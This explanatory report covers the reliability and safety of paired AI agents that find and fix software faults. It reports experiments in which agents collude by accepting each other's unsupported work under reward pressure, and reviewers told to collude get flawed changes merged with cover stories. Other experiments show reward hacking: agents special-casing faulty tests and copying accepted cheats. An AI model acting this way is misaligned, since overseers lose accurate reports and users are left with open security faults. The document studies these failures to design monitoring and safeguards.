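On ten of the task sequences, pairs running Gemma 4 31B accepted each other's unsupported work in 14 per cent of episodes, compared with 85 per cent for pairs running Gemini 3.7 Flash. Being good at the tasks did not help. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks but broke the rule in 82 per cent of episodes. Competent pairs are under more pressure to break the rule because their rejections are wrong more often.

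Luo and colleagues then trained a Qwen model with a reward that depended on whether the log had arrived instead of whether a guess had turned out right. Mutual acceptance fell from 65 per cent of episodes to 1 per cent, even though the agents still received the old feedback during the game. This supports the view that the reward caused the behaviour.

The same pressure could arise with software repairs, where far fewer than 87 per cent of first attempts are correct. In the P2Patch experiment, the finder bypassed about 42 per cent of the patches it attacked, so at most 58 per cent were correct. Under the reward in this game, approving such patches without testing them would earn up to 5.8 points on average, while rejecting them would earn as little as 4.2.

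### Removing the reward, the partner or the memory

A firm that discovered this behaviour would probably first change the reward or replace one of the agents. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested both remedies in a shorter version of the game, using models from three companies. For each model, he saved the histories of 15 pairs just after both agents had accepted each other's unsupported work for the second time. He then resumed each one under different conditions. The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

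| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Agents told that the reward has stopped | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| One agent replaced, reward stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
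| Both memories wiped, reward continues | 12 | 79 | 16 |
| Both memories wiped, reward stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pairs that never received a reward never accepted each other's work, so the reward was needed to start the behaviour, though not to sustain it. One DeepSeek agent noted that the reward had stopped and that it should still follow the protocol, but accepted its partner's work anyway.

Replacing one agent worked only after the reward had stopped, and only because the newcomer followed the rule. The agent that stayed still accepted unsupported work in 73, 99 and 56 per cent of its verdicts for the three models. While the reward continued, the old pattern often returned. Within five episodes, both agents had accepted each other's work at least twice in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, all 15 DeepSeek runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs. Using a different company's model for the newcomer did not reliably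 prevent this.

Wiping both memories ended the behaviour in every pair if the reward had also stopped. Deleting only part of the memory was less reliable. GPT-6-Luna followed the rule again after Cahyono deleted the record of its past conversations, but DeepSeek's behaviour barely changed whichever part was deleted.

These rates may be higher than those of agents in general, because Cahyono selected pairs that had already broken the rule within ten episodes. The type of task also mattered. In a small test where GPT-6-Luna searched databases instead of checking code, telling the agents that the reward had stopped reduced mutual acceptance to 1 of 25 episodes.

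### Were the agents really colluding?

The main objection to both studies is that the agents could not satisfy the rule and that most of the work they accepted was sound. A person who repeatedly had to reject good work because of a message limit might also start accepting summaries. Cahyono himself says this adaptation is reasonable at first and becomes a problem only when it persists.

His own results strengthen the objection. He lifted the message limit, told the agents that they could send complete logs, and planted faults in one agent's work. The agents that had been breaking the rule then accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45, 0 of 45 and 2 of 45 cases, and agents with wiped memories never accepted it. In a smaller test of GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked each agent whether its partner's complete log had arrived. The partner lost 10 points if the agent honestly answered "no", but none of the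 60 answers was a lie.

These agents broke a rule about procedure, but they did not knowingly let bad work through or cover for each other. That is much less serious than a finder and fixer hiding an open fault. No published experiment seems to have tested a finder that has a working proof of vulnerability and would gain by withholding it.

However, the objection doesn't explain everything, because the agents sometimes skipped evidence they could have had. Luo and colleagues also ran a version in which the agents could send complete logs from the beginning. Their untrained model still accepted work without receiving the complete log in 47.5 per cent of its verdicts, or 35 per cent under a looser check that ignored formatting differences.

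Suppose the machine that runs proofs of vulnerability is often out of service, and the agents have to approve patches from written summaries. Cahyono's results suggest that the agents would return to proper testing if someone repaired the machine and told them, but they might keep relying on the summaries if nobody told them about the repair.

### Agents with orders to collude

Other experiments instruct agents to collude, which shows what they can do but not whether they would start on their own. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) simulated a board of reviewers deciding whether to merge software changes. Each of the 36 changes contained a flaw, such as a missing access check or a password written into the code. The colluding reviewers had a private motive for approving the change and a cover story that sounded like a sensible engineering compromise. They got the flawed change approved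 in 316 of 504 attempts (63 per cent). In an earlier pilot, reviewers without instructions to collude never produced a majority for approval.

Collusion is harder to recognise when honest agents also fail often. Suppose honest agents let a flaw through a third of the time and colluding agents always do. A firm that saw a 1 per cent chance of collusion should raise its estimate to only about 3 per cent after one flawed release.

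### Copying a cheat that worked

A bad practice can also spread among agents that have never worked together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Vaid told them not to tailor their code to the tests, and to report any problem they could not solve as specified. An agent could cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the expected answer. A fixer could do much the same by writing a patch that rejects the finder's exact proof file but leaves the fault in place.

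Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Among those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat reduced later cheating but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Agents probably treated acceptance as permission, since they often gave it as their reason for copying. But the record also contained working code that passed the faulty test, which no honest solution could do, and that code was useful to them whether the cheat had been accepted or rejected.

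Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The effect didn't last, and all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule. In a different experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were given a new problem in the same conversation. Of these, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent.

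Most of these experiments used one model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. In all 84 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat. A firm's choice of model could therefore matter a great deal, although a model that doesn't copy this cheat might still cheat in other ways.

Cheating can also start without a researcher planting it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. One found a way to trick the program that checked them, and the system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents came across the fraudulent ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that bad behaviour also seems to have spread between agents in real incidents in 2026. It cautions that it is unclear how strong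 the effect is, because the agents that found others' suggestions were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

### Agreement, habit or imitation?

Agents can let faults through together for different reasons. They may have an agreement, in which each lets faults through because it expects the other to do the same. They may be acting out of habit, repeating what worked before regardless of who their partner is. Or they may be imitating something that another agent got away with. The payoff table describes an unspoken agreement, but most of the experimental evidence fits habit or imitation better.

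Only 9 of Cahyono's 45 pairs began with an explicit agreement. In one, an agent suggested, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". These pairs carried on after the reward stopped, as the others did. More tellingly, agents kept accepting the work of a new partner that rejected theirs every time. An agent that was only keeping a bargain would have had good reason to stop.

The partner still had some influence, since GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents accepted less often beside the newcomer than beside their old partner. Agents can also have an agreement without stating it. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, report on a simulation built by other researchers in which nobody had told the agents to collude. The agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

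How a firm can stop the behaviour depends on its cause. Replacing one agent should end an agreement, at least until the new agent learns to join in, but it leaves the other agent's habit in place. Wiping both agents' memories ends a habit, though a reward that favours silence can bring it back. Neither step removes an example that other agents can copy. If a fixer has merged a patch that rejects the finder's proof file without fixing the fault, a new fixer with an empty memory can still read that patch and write another like it.

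## Why might both agents miss the same fault without colluding?

When the finder reports nothing, the code may be clean, the two agents may be colluding to hide faults, or both may be missing the same fault. The loop stops in all three cases, and the firm's records look the same. A shared blind spot may explain the P2Patch runs in which the finder gave up on a patch that still let an attack through, since both agents ran the same small model.

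### Code that is hard for both agents

Suppose a fixer leaves a fault in 7.6 per cent of its changes, and the finder would miss 22 per cent of faults spread evenly over those changes. Multiplying the two rates suggests that 1.7 per cent of changes get through with a fault in them. This is right only if the finder does equally well on the changes that the fixer tends to get wrong. Often it won't, because some code is hard for both. The same averages could come from these rates:

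| | Easy changes (80%) | Hard changes (20%) | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixer leaves a fault | 2% | 30% | 7.6% |
| Finder would miss it | 10% | 70% | 22% |
| Fault escapes both | 0.2% | 21% | 4.4% |

Faults now escape 2.6 times as often as the multiplication suggests, and nearly all of them are in the hard fifth of the changes. Within each column the agents err independently. They don't need to communicate, or even to run the same model. In general,

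chance of escape = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

where the covariance measures how far the two rates rise and fall together. Here it is 2.7 percentage points, more than the product itself.

Eckhardt and Lee developed this model at NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). It covers programs that separate teams write to the same specification so that a majority vote can correct individual mistakes. They proved that such programs fail independently, on average, only if every input is equally hard. In one hypothetical example, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Five programs would keep the chance of a wrong majority below one in a billion if failures were independent, but seventeen are needed because some inputs are harder than others.

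Ghanem applies the model to AI systems that build and test software. He argues that using the same AI model for both tasks increases the covariance, because an AI model that treats a flawed pattern as normal is likely both to write it and to overlook it.

Adding a second finder with the same strengths and weaknesses would lower the escape rate in the table only from 4.4 to 3.0 per cent. If all three agents erred independently, the rate would be about 0.4 per cent. At worst, as *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out, two reviewers with the same blind spots miss about as much together as either does alone.

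A finder with different weaknesses would help much more. Suppose it misses 25 per cent of faults in easy changes but only 10 per cent in hard ones. Its average is still 22 per cent, yet only 1 per cent of changes now get through with a fault, because the finder does best on the hard changes, where the fixer is weakest. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs built by different methods and showed that diverse methods make simultaneous failures less likely. A firm might therefore add a fuzzer, although that would help mainly with faults that cause crashes.

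### 27 students and 48 AI-written programs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program, which decides from radar readings whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. However, two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

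About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, one task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student tested for only one of these angles. Copying is an unlikely explanation, since every shared fault in the early analysis involved students from both universities.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and the original specification. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of 69 attempts produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On a million further inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. One very poor program accounts for about 85 of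 those 115. Excluding it leaves about 30 expected joint failures and at least 419 actual ones.

Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them.

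Ron and colleagues then had every possible group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they regard as strong evidence that redundancy helps even when failures are correlated. That is fair, but these averages overstate the gain for a typical program. Much of the drop came from outvoting the one poor program, as the other 47 averaged only about 173 failures. Some groups still failed 419 times, presumably because at least two members shared the circle mistake.

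A firm with several finders has an advantage over these voters because it doesn't need a majority. If one finder produces a working proof of vulnerability, the referee can confirm it even if every other finder missed the fault. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests how much this could matter. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. The last figure overstates what the models know, since some of the 15 will pick the right option by luck. More importantly, nobody can tell which model is right without already knowing the law, whereas a referee can run a proof.

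### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three prompt styles. They kept only the programs that passed some basic tests. On ordinary inputs, an average of 65.9 per cent of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, rising to 71.8 per cent on edge cases, such as the largest input allowed.

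Majority votes among three or five programs achieved less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and only about a quarter when all the programs came from one model. Changing the prompt hardly helped, so telling a finder to "think differently" from the fixer is unlikely to be enough.

The calculation of how much overlap to expect by chance treated all the tests in each group as equally hard, so some of the observed overlap may only reflect hard tests. That makes the overlap weaker evidence that the models resemble each other, but it matters less to a firm, because a fault that is hard for all models escapes just as easily as one that only two similar models would miss.

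The evidence conflicts on whether the problem is getting worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models on multiple-choice questions and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. But on the contest problems, the strongest models shared fewer failures with other models than the weak ones did.

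The type of task may explain the difference. Weak models often failed the contest problems in the same simple way, for example by writing programs that were too slow for large inputs, and the strongest models avoided this. In a multiple-choice test, models that rule out the obviously wrong answers may still choose the same plausible wrong one. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear which pattern today's finders and fixers follow.

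Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were correct. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. A firm that uses a language model as its referee could have the same problem if the model reads patches instead of running proofs.

### Does it help to separate the finder from the fixer?

Most of this research compares models that do the same job. The risk in a closed loop depends on whether the finder misses the faults that the fixer leaves. Ghanem predicts that models with a common origin will fail together when they build, defend and test software, but nobody has measured this across all three roles.

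*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) comes close for two of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, such as a room-booking system, and wrote its own tests for them. Other agents, which had not seen the builder's conversation, then wrote tests from the specification and the code. Sion and April ran all the tests against versions of the services with 46 planted faults.

| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults caught |
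|---|---|
| The builder itself | 85.1% |
| The same model with a fresh memory | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, from another company | 85.1% |

The fresh copy did better because the builder had failed to test some subtle behaviour that it had programmed correctly. For instance, the builder tied the keys that prevent double payments to a user rather than to one login session, but none of its tests would have failed if a later change had broken this.

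On this evidence, a firm might gain more by giving the finder a separate memory than by buying it from another supplier. This conclusion is tentative because the experiment used only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been the weaker tester. The researchers' hidden tests also detected no faults in the builder's own programs, so the experiment couldn't show whether a copy of the builder would miss the builder's own mistakes, which is where a shared blind spot would do the most damage.

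### How many faults are left?

A firm can estimate what remains by having two finders search the same version of the software separately, before the fixer changes anything. Suppose the first reports 40 faults, the second reports 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second finder found half of the first one's 40. If it also found half of all the faults, its 30 reports suggest a total of

40 × 30 / 20 = 60

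Between them, the finders reported 50 different faults, so about 10 remain.

This estimate is rough, since an overlap of 15 instead of 20 would raise it to 80. Shared blind spots also make it too low. If the software contained another 40 faults that neither finder could recognise, neither list would change and the estimate would still be 60, although the true total was 100. If two copies of one finder reported the same 40 faults, they would appear to have found everything.

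Milder differences in difficulty have a similar effect. If two finders with the miss rates in the first table search code that contains 100 of the fixer's faults, each would report 42.6 on average, with 24.2 in common. The total estimated from those counts would be only 75.

The estimate can also be too high. If one finder concentrates on memory errors and the other on login checks, their lists will overlap very little even if each has found nearly everything in its own area. The estimate also rises if the firm mistakes two differently worded reports of one fault for two separate faults.

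### Planting faults to test the finder

A firm can also plant known faults in a copy of the software and count how many the finder reports. If the finder misses all of them, the lack of other reports is little evidence that the rest of the code is sound. Reporting most of them would show that the finder is at least working.

But the result applies only to faults like the planted ones. The finder in the first table would catch 78 per cent of faults planted evenly across easy and hard changes, but only 43 per cent of the faults that the fixer leaves, because most of those are in hard changes. If the fixer left 100 faults, the finder would report 43. A firm that relied on the 78 per cent figure would then estimate that there had been about 55 faults and that 12 remained, when 57 did.

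The 2025 DARPA contest had the same limitation, since nobody knows how many real faults the systems missed.

Ghanem proposes measuring this bias by dividing the finder's miss rate on the fixer's own faults by its miss rate on faults planted independently. In the example, that is 57 per cent divided by 22 per cent, or 2.6, the same ratio as before. A result of 1 would mean the two agents err independently. He recommends calculating the ratio separately for each type of fault and repeating the test whenever either model changes.

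The firm needs a collection of the fixer's own faults, including ones the finder missed, which is hard to assemble. It could gather these from human reviewers, customers' complaints and past attacks. The collection would still leave out any fault that everybody has missed, so the ratio could be too low.

A poor score doesn't always mean that an agent is bad at finding faults, either. After their experiment, Sion and April discovered that their software had counted 282 of the checking agents' tests as invalid because it couldn't run them. One of the building agents had noticed the problem when it received the resulting complaints about its code, and had left the code unchanged.

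A good score can mislead too. Ghanem warns that anyone who learns which faults a firm plants can tune a system to find them, so the firm should keep these faults secret and replace them regularly. A finder colluding with the fixer could also pass the test if it recognised the planted faults and reported only those.

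## What keeps such a loop stable, and what does it cost?

Testing can reveal that a finder or fixer is unreliable, but a firm still has to limit the damage these agents can do while they run. Most of the failures described so far have a known safeguard, usually one that engineers first used in older automated systems. Nearly all of these safeguards slow the loop down or leave some faults unfixed for longer.

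### Stopping the swings

The fixer that made the website's filter swing had a gain of 0.8 and readings that were two rounds old. With a gain below 0.618, the filter would settle. To avoid overshooting altogether, the gain has to be much lower:

*k* ≤ *d*ᵈ / (*d* + 1)ᵈ⁺¹

The highest gain at which the error shrinks without changing sign is the largest value of *z*ᵈ(1 − *z*) for *z* between 0 and 1, where *d* is the delay in rounds. For a delay of two rounds, it is 4/27, or about 0.148. At that gain, an error of 10 takes nine rounds to fall below 1.

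Waiting works better here. If the fixer keeps its gain of 0.8 but acts only every third round, when its reading reflects its last correction, the error falls to 2 after the first round and 0.4 after the fourth. But the fixer ignores anything new that happens between corrections. Waiting also requires an accurate estimate of the delay. If the estimate were one round, the fixer would act every second round and make the filter 7.6 units too lax before settling.

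Another safeguard is to use separate thresholds for taking an action and reversing it. A system might remove a server after three failed health checks in a row and restore it only after ten passes. If a healthy server fails 10 per cent of its checks at random, a rule that reacts to single failures removes it about 90 times in 1,000 checks. The stricter rule removes it about once. However, a server that has really failed receives traffic for two more checks.

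A firm can demand more evidence for reversing a code change than for making it, but it needs a record of earlier changes to do so. Khurana and Jain (2025), in *SoK: Measuring What Matters for Closed-Loop Security Agents*, surveyed 21 works and report that repair agents with a record of earlier attempts avoid reintroducing old faults. The published systems they compared also differ in many other ways, so the record may not be the only reason.

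Running two agents at very different speeds can also keep them stable when both correct the same error. If Ford's load balancer acts every minute and the power manager every hour, the balancer will have settled before the power manager takes its next reading. But the power manager may take an hour to notice a problem that only it can fix. This approach would not have helped the online shop, where the two agents had different goals and would have undone each other's work more slowly.

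### Preventing clashing writes

The simplest way to prevent clashing writes is to give each setting one owner and make every other agent send requests to that owner. This creates a bottleneck, and if the owner misjudges a request, no other agent can correct the mistake.

When several agents must edit the same file, the system can check, at the moment an agent writes, that the agent read the latest version. If an agent read version 41 and another has since saved version 42, the system rejects the first agent's write. That agent then has to read the file again and redo its work. The check and the write must happen as a single step, or another change could happen between them. AWS's slow Enactor checked its plan only at the start, so it overwrote a newer one.

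This safeguard causes the most repeated work for slow agents. If a repair takes *T* minutes and other agents change the file at random, once every *M* minutes on average, the repair needs e^(*T*/*M*) attempts on average. A 20-minute repair needs an average of 1.4 attempts if the file changes once an hour, but 7.4 if it changes every ten minutes. Reserving the file briefly would avoid the repeats, but all other agents would have to wait to change it.

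Neither safeguard catches incompatible changes to different files. On the hypothetical photo website, no agent had overwritten another's work, but the album service depended on the image service. The firm would have to test the new versions together before releasing either.

### Keeping one mistake small

A limit on how much capacity one agent may remove can stop a false alarm from becoming an outage. AWS announced such a limit for its load balancers after October 2025. If 100 servers are running at 80 per cent of capacity, removing more than 20 overloads the rest. But the limit also applies when the alarm is real. Suppose the servers are running at half capacity, 30 have failed, and an agent may remove only ten. Twenty broken servers remain among the 90 in service, so about 22 per cent of requests fail, although the 70 healthy servers could have handled them all.

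A firm can also restrict the types of action its agents can take. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes a repair system whose agents can propose only seven types of action, such as restarting a service. A separate program checks each proposal before carrying it out, so safety does not depend on trusting the agent. But the agent can still choose the wrong permitted action, and it cannot propose a repair outside the seven types.

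Staged release limits how far a bad change can spread. Cloudflare (2025) reports that part of its network failed for about 25 minutes on 5 December 2025, affecting customers who accounted for roughly 28 per cent of its web traffic. Engineers had been adding protection against React2Shell, a widespread fault disclosed two days earlier. Cyber Daily's *Cloudflare’s own goal briefly disrupts more than a quarter* (2025) reports that one of their changes reached the whole network without a gradual rollout. If it had first gone to a representative 1 per cent of the network, it would have put about 0.3 per cent of traffic at risk. But gradual release also delays protection. With four stages six hours apart, the last machines stay exposed for 18 hours after the first receive the fix.

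A *circuit breaker* halts automatic action when a measurement crosses a set limit, such as ten reversals in a day. Azure's limit on automatic healing stopped the leap-day cascade, but China's market breaker probably sped up the selling it was meant to slow. For a finder and fixer, the breaker should stop changes to the affected service, call a person and let the finder keep searching. Faults then stay unfixed until that person arrives. An attacker who can cause ten reversals could also use the breaker to switch off repairs.

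### Making suppression harder

Both agents may benefit from a lenient evaluator, so neither should be able to choose it or edit its tests. Even an independent evaluator can be too generous. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) simulated agents that propose updates to themselves and an evaluator that overrates the proposals. When the overrating was severe, a naive rule let harm through in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns, while a strict rule never did. The strict rule accepted only about 66 per cent of the useful updates with samples of 5,000 but all of them with samples of 20,000, so more testing can keep a strict rule from rejecting useful updates.

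Random re-checks discourage agents from closing findings that are still open, much as repeat measurements probably helped keep Gujarat's auditors honest. If 5 per cent of closed findings are still open, re-checking 60 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. If the checker notices only half of the open findings it re-checks, it needs to re-check about 120 for the same chance.

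Separate rewards also help. The firm could reward the finder for faults the referee confirms and the fixer for faults that stay closed for, say, 90 days. Neither agent would then gain from a short list of open findings, but the firm could not decide the fixer's reward until 90 days after each repair.

Resetting the agents' memory can break a habit of approving unsupported work, but it also erases useful experience. In *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026), an agent that turned past incidents into repair instructions resolved recurring faults up to 2.1 times faster than one without memory. A reasonable compromise is to delete the agents' conversations but keep failed tests and proven repairs where neither agent can edit them. This may not remove the habit completely, since some of Vaid's agents cheated after reading only a predecessor's notes.

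### Is it worth waiting a day?

Suppose a firm holds every finished repair for 24 hours before it goes live. Let *b* be the chance that a repair would disrupt the service, *s* the share of such repairs that the firm would catch during the wait, and *H* the cost of releasing one. Let *a* be the chance that an attacker breaks in through the open fault that day, and *L* the resulting loss. Waiting pays if

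*b* × *s* × *H* > *a* × *L*

If a bad release costs $50,000, a break-in costs $1 million, and the firm would catch half of the bad repairs, *b* must be more than 40 times *a*.

| Chance of a break-in that day (*a*) | Waiting pays if the share of bad repairs (*b*) is above |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 20% |
| 1% | 40% |
| 2.5% or more | never |

OpenAI's developers rolled back 0.53 per cent of patches. At that rate, waiting is better only if the daily chance of a break-in is below about 0.013 per cent, or one every 20 years. On PatchBench's difficult tasks, more than a fifth of the best agent's patches blocked the attacks but stopped the program from working properly. At that failure rate, waiting is better unless break-ins would happen more than about once every six months.

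The chance of a break-in varies even more. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes its figure from attacks that the security firm Rapid7 tracked from July to September 2026. Attackers never use most faults, however. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an investment firm's newsletter, cites an older estimate that attackers had used only about 6 per cent of published faults. Together, the figures suggest that attacks on a typical fault have roughly a 0.6 per cent chance of starting on any given day of the first week after disclosure. The chance that they hit a particular firm that day is lower still. AI has probably raised the 6 per cent by making exploits easier to write.

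That average does not predict what happens in urgent cases. Moses, Amazon's security chief, reports that attackers began using React2Shell within hours of its disclosure, and that an attack on a fault in the programming language PHP came four days before the fault's disclosure in October 2026. If *a* is above 2.5 per cent and the repair closes the fault, the firm in the example should release the repair immediately, even if it expects the repair to disrupt the service.

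The benefit also depends on what happens during the wait. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) advises administrators to install a patch once the falling risk that it is defective no longer outweighs the rising risk of attack. Of the 112 patches studied, vendors later revised or withdrew 20, and the median time before the problem became public was 17.5 days. Waiting a day for other users to complain would therefore catch few bad patches. If the wait caught one bad patch in 20 instead of half of them, every threshold in the table would be ten times as high. A fixer's patch for a private program has no other users, so the firm would have to test it during that day by attacking it or trying it on a few machines.

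An open-source project should do its waiting before it publishes the repair, since attackers can read it too.

If a fixer finishes in 45 minutes, as the systems in the 2025 DARPA contest did on average, a 24-hour wait makes the exposure 33 times as long. The wait is still short compared with current patching times. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days to patch faults that attackers are known to have used.

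Some software tools already wait before installing new versions of the libraries they use, mainly to avoid malicious ones. In one attack that GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes, poisoned versions were available for only about two hours, but that is long enough for an automatic updater to pick them up. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites a review of ten such attacks, in eight of which the poisoned versions were available for less than a week. *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) objects that waiting also delays security fixes. A firm can avoid much of that delay by making routine updates wait and letting urgent fixes through after a shorter check.

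### Where does a person add most?

Ghanem doubts that having a person approve every repair is worth much when there are many repairs. He proposes that an accountable person set an *action envelope* in advance, meaning the actions that agents may take without approval and the limits on those actions. The organisation must be able to reverse each of these actions quickly enough to tolerate a mistake. Agents can then act at full speed, and people check a sample of the actions afterwards. Actions outside the envelope need approval, and agents may not take them if there is no time to get it.

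Ghanem applies the idea to specific actions:

| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing on an isolated test system | The agent alone |
| Attacking an isolated copy of the software | The agent, within limits set in advance |
| Releasing a patch, with fixed tests and automatic rollback | The agent, within limits set in advance |
| Releasing a patch without those protections | A person, each time |
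| Changing login or encryption code | A person, each time |
| Changing the specification or the envelope, or retraining a model | Always a person |

The third row is too permissive if an agent may also roll back a security repair at any time. An envelope should therefore list releases and rollbacks separately, with stricter limits on rollbacks that reopen a published fault.

Firms also need to test whether an action is reversible. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) surveyed 50 agent systems, 38of which were not research systems. Nearly all of those 38 offered human approval and isolation, but none offered actions designed to undo an agent's effects on the outside world. They relied on preventing such effects and on restoring saved local files.

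Ghanem reserves three responsibilities for people: deciding what the software should do, answering for the results, and halting the agents. Only the first could have settled the shop's dispute over its old card terminals. The halt must work independently of the agents' models, because an attacker who has compromised a model may also have compromised every check that depends on it. Ghanem recommends rehearsing the halt and measuring how long it takes. He supports his proposal with argument rather than experiment, and leaves each organisation to set most of the thresholds.

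One objection is that attacks move faster than people can approve responses. Ezra and Zhang report that in the campaign against print-management software, AI agents went from an empty workspace to their first break-in in under four hours, then broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. An envelope of pre-approved actions helps only if somebody foresaw the response needed. In *Rising From the Ashes*, Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026) argue that agents could repair a program during an attack, before any person could react, but warn that a repair that keeps the program running may be worse than a crash if it lets the attacker past an access check. For an unfamiliar attack, the safest response to authorise in advance may be to shut down the affected service, although some attackers may want that.

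Another objection is that people who watch a usually reliable system stop checking it. Ghanem cites research that found this in both experts and novices, and that training did little to prevent it. He suggests planting faults to keep reviewers alert, and having them record their own judgement before they see the agent's. He predicts that having reviewers check a sample properly will catch more problems than having them approve everything.

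Whether reviewing fewer patches more carefully catches more bad ones depends on how the sample is chosen. Suppose agents produce 200 patches a day, one of them bad, and a reviewer has eight hours. Reviewing them all leaves 2.4 minutes for each, and the reviewer might catch the bad one 10 per cent of the time. With a random sample of 20, the reviewer has 24 minutes for each and might recognise a bad patch 80 per cent of the time, but the sample contains it on only one day in ten, so the overall catch rate falls to 8 per cent. If the reviewer instead chose the 20 riskiest patches and these included the bad one half the time, the rate would be 40 per cent.

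Proper review also takes a lot of effort. Wheeler quotes 1Password's researchers, who warn that checking a complex patch often takes at least as much understanding as writing a correct one. That is a good reason to focus reviewers' time on login code and other high-risk changes.

### When the agents have different owners

An AI company's agent may report faults to a volunteer project, another company's agent may send the patches, and agents at hundreds of firms may install the patched software. Each owner can limit its own agents, but nobody can measure the gain of the whole loop or halt it.

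The project's maintainers have the most control because every change passes through them. They can require a working demonstration of the fault with each report, limit how many reports one sender may file, reject patches based on outdated code, and block an agent that misbehaves. Wikipedia controls its bots in a similar way. Much of the work of enforcing such rules falls on volunteer maintainers, who may already have more reports than they can handle.

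Firms that install the software can avoid updating all at once by choosing random delays. If 1,000 firms spread their updates evenly over 48 hours, only about 21 install a new version in the first hour. If those firms quickly report a bad version where the other agents will see it, the remaining firms can avoid it. But when the new version is sound, the last firms to update stay exposed to the flaws it fixes for two days.

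Beattie and colleagues admit that their advice to wait a fixed time before patching would become much less effective if everyone followed it, because nobody would be trying the patches early. Automatic scanners can still inspect a new version while everyone waits, but Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* warns that patient attackers may delay their malicious code until the wait ends.

Secrets are also harder to keep among many owners. Open-source projects often keep a fault secret until a patch is ready, so that affected organisations can prepare. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose agents found an exploit before the public patch, with only a rough idea of what the fault was about. If a project tells 50 owners in advance and each has a 1 per cent chance of revealing something about the fault, the chance of a leak is about 39 per cent. Telling fewer owners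 reduces that risk but leaves more owners unprepared when the patch comes out.

### What should an operator measure?

Khurana and Jain argue that security failures often occur where one stage hands its work to the next, yet most tests of security agents examine one stage and then start afresh. They call for tests that keep the same software, records and agent memory from stage to stage. They also propose a score for the whole loop:

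score = efficacy × efficiency

Efficacy is a weighted average of the share of targets repaired, the share of those repairs that survive stricter checks, and speed. Efficiency compares the abilities an agent used, such as planning and memory, with what the task required. Multiplying the two means that an agent that fails gets no credit for efficiency.

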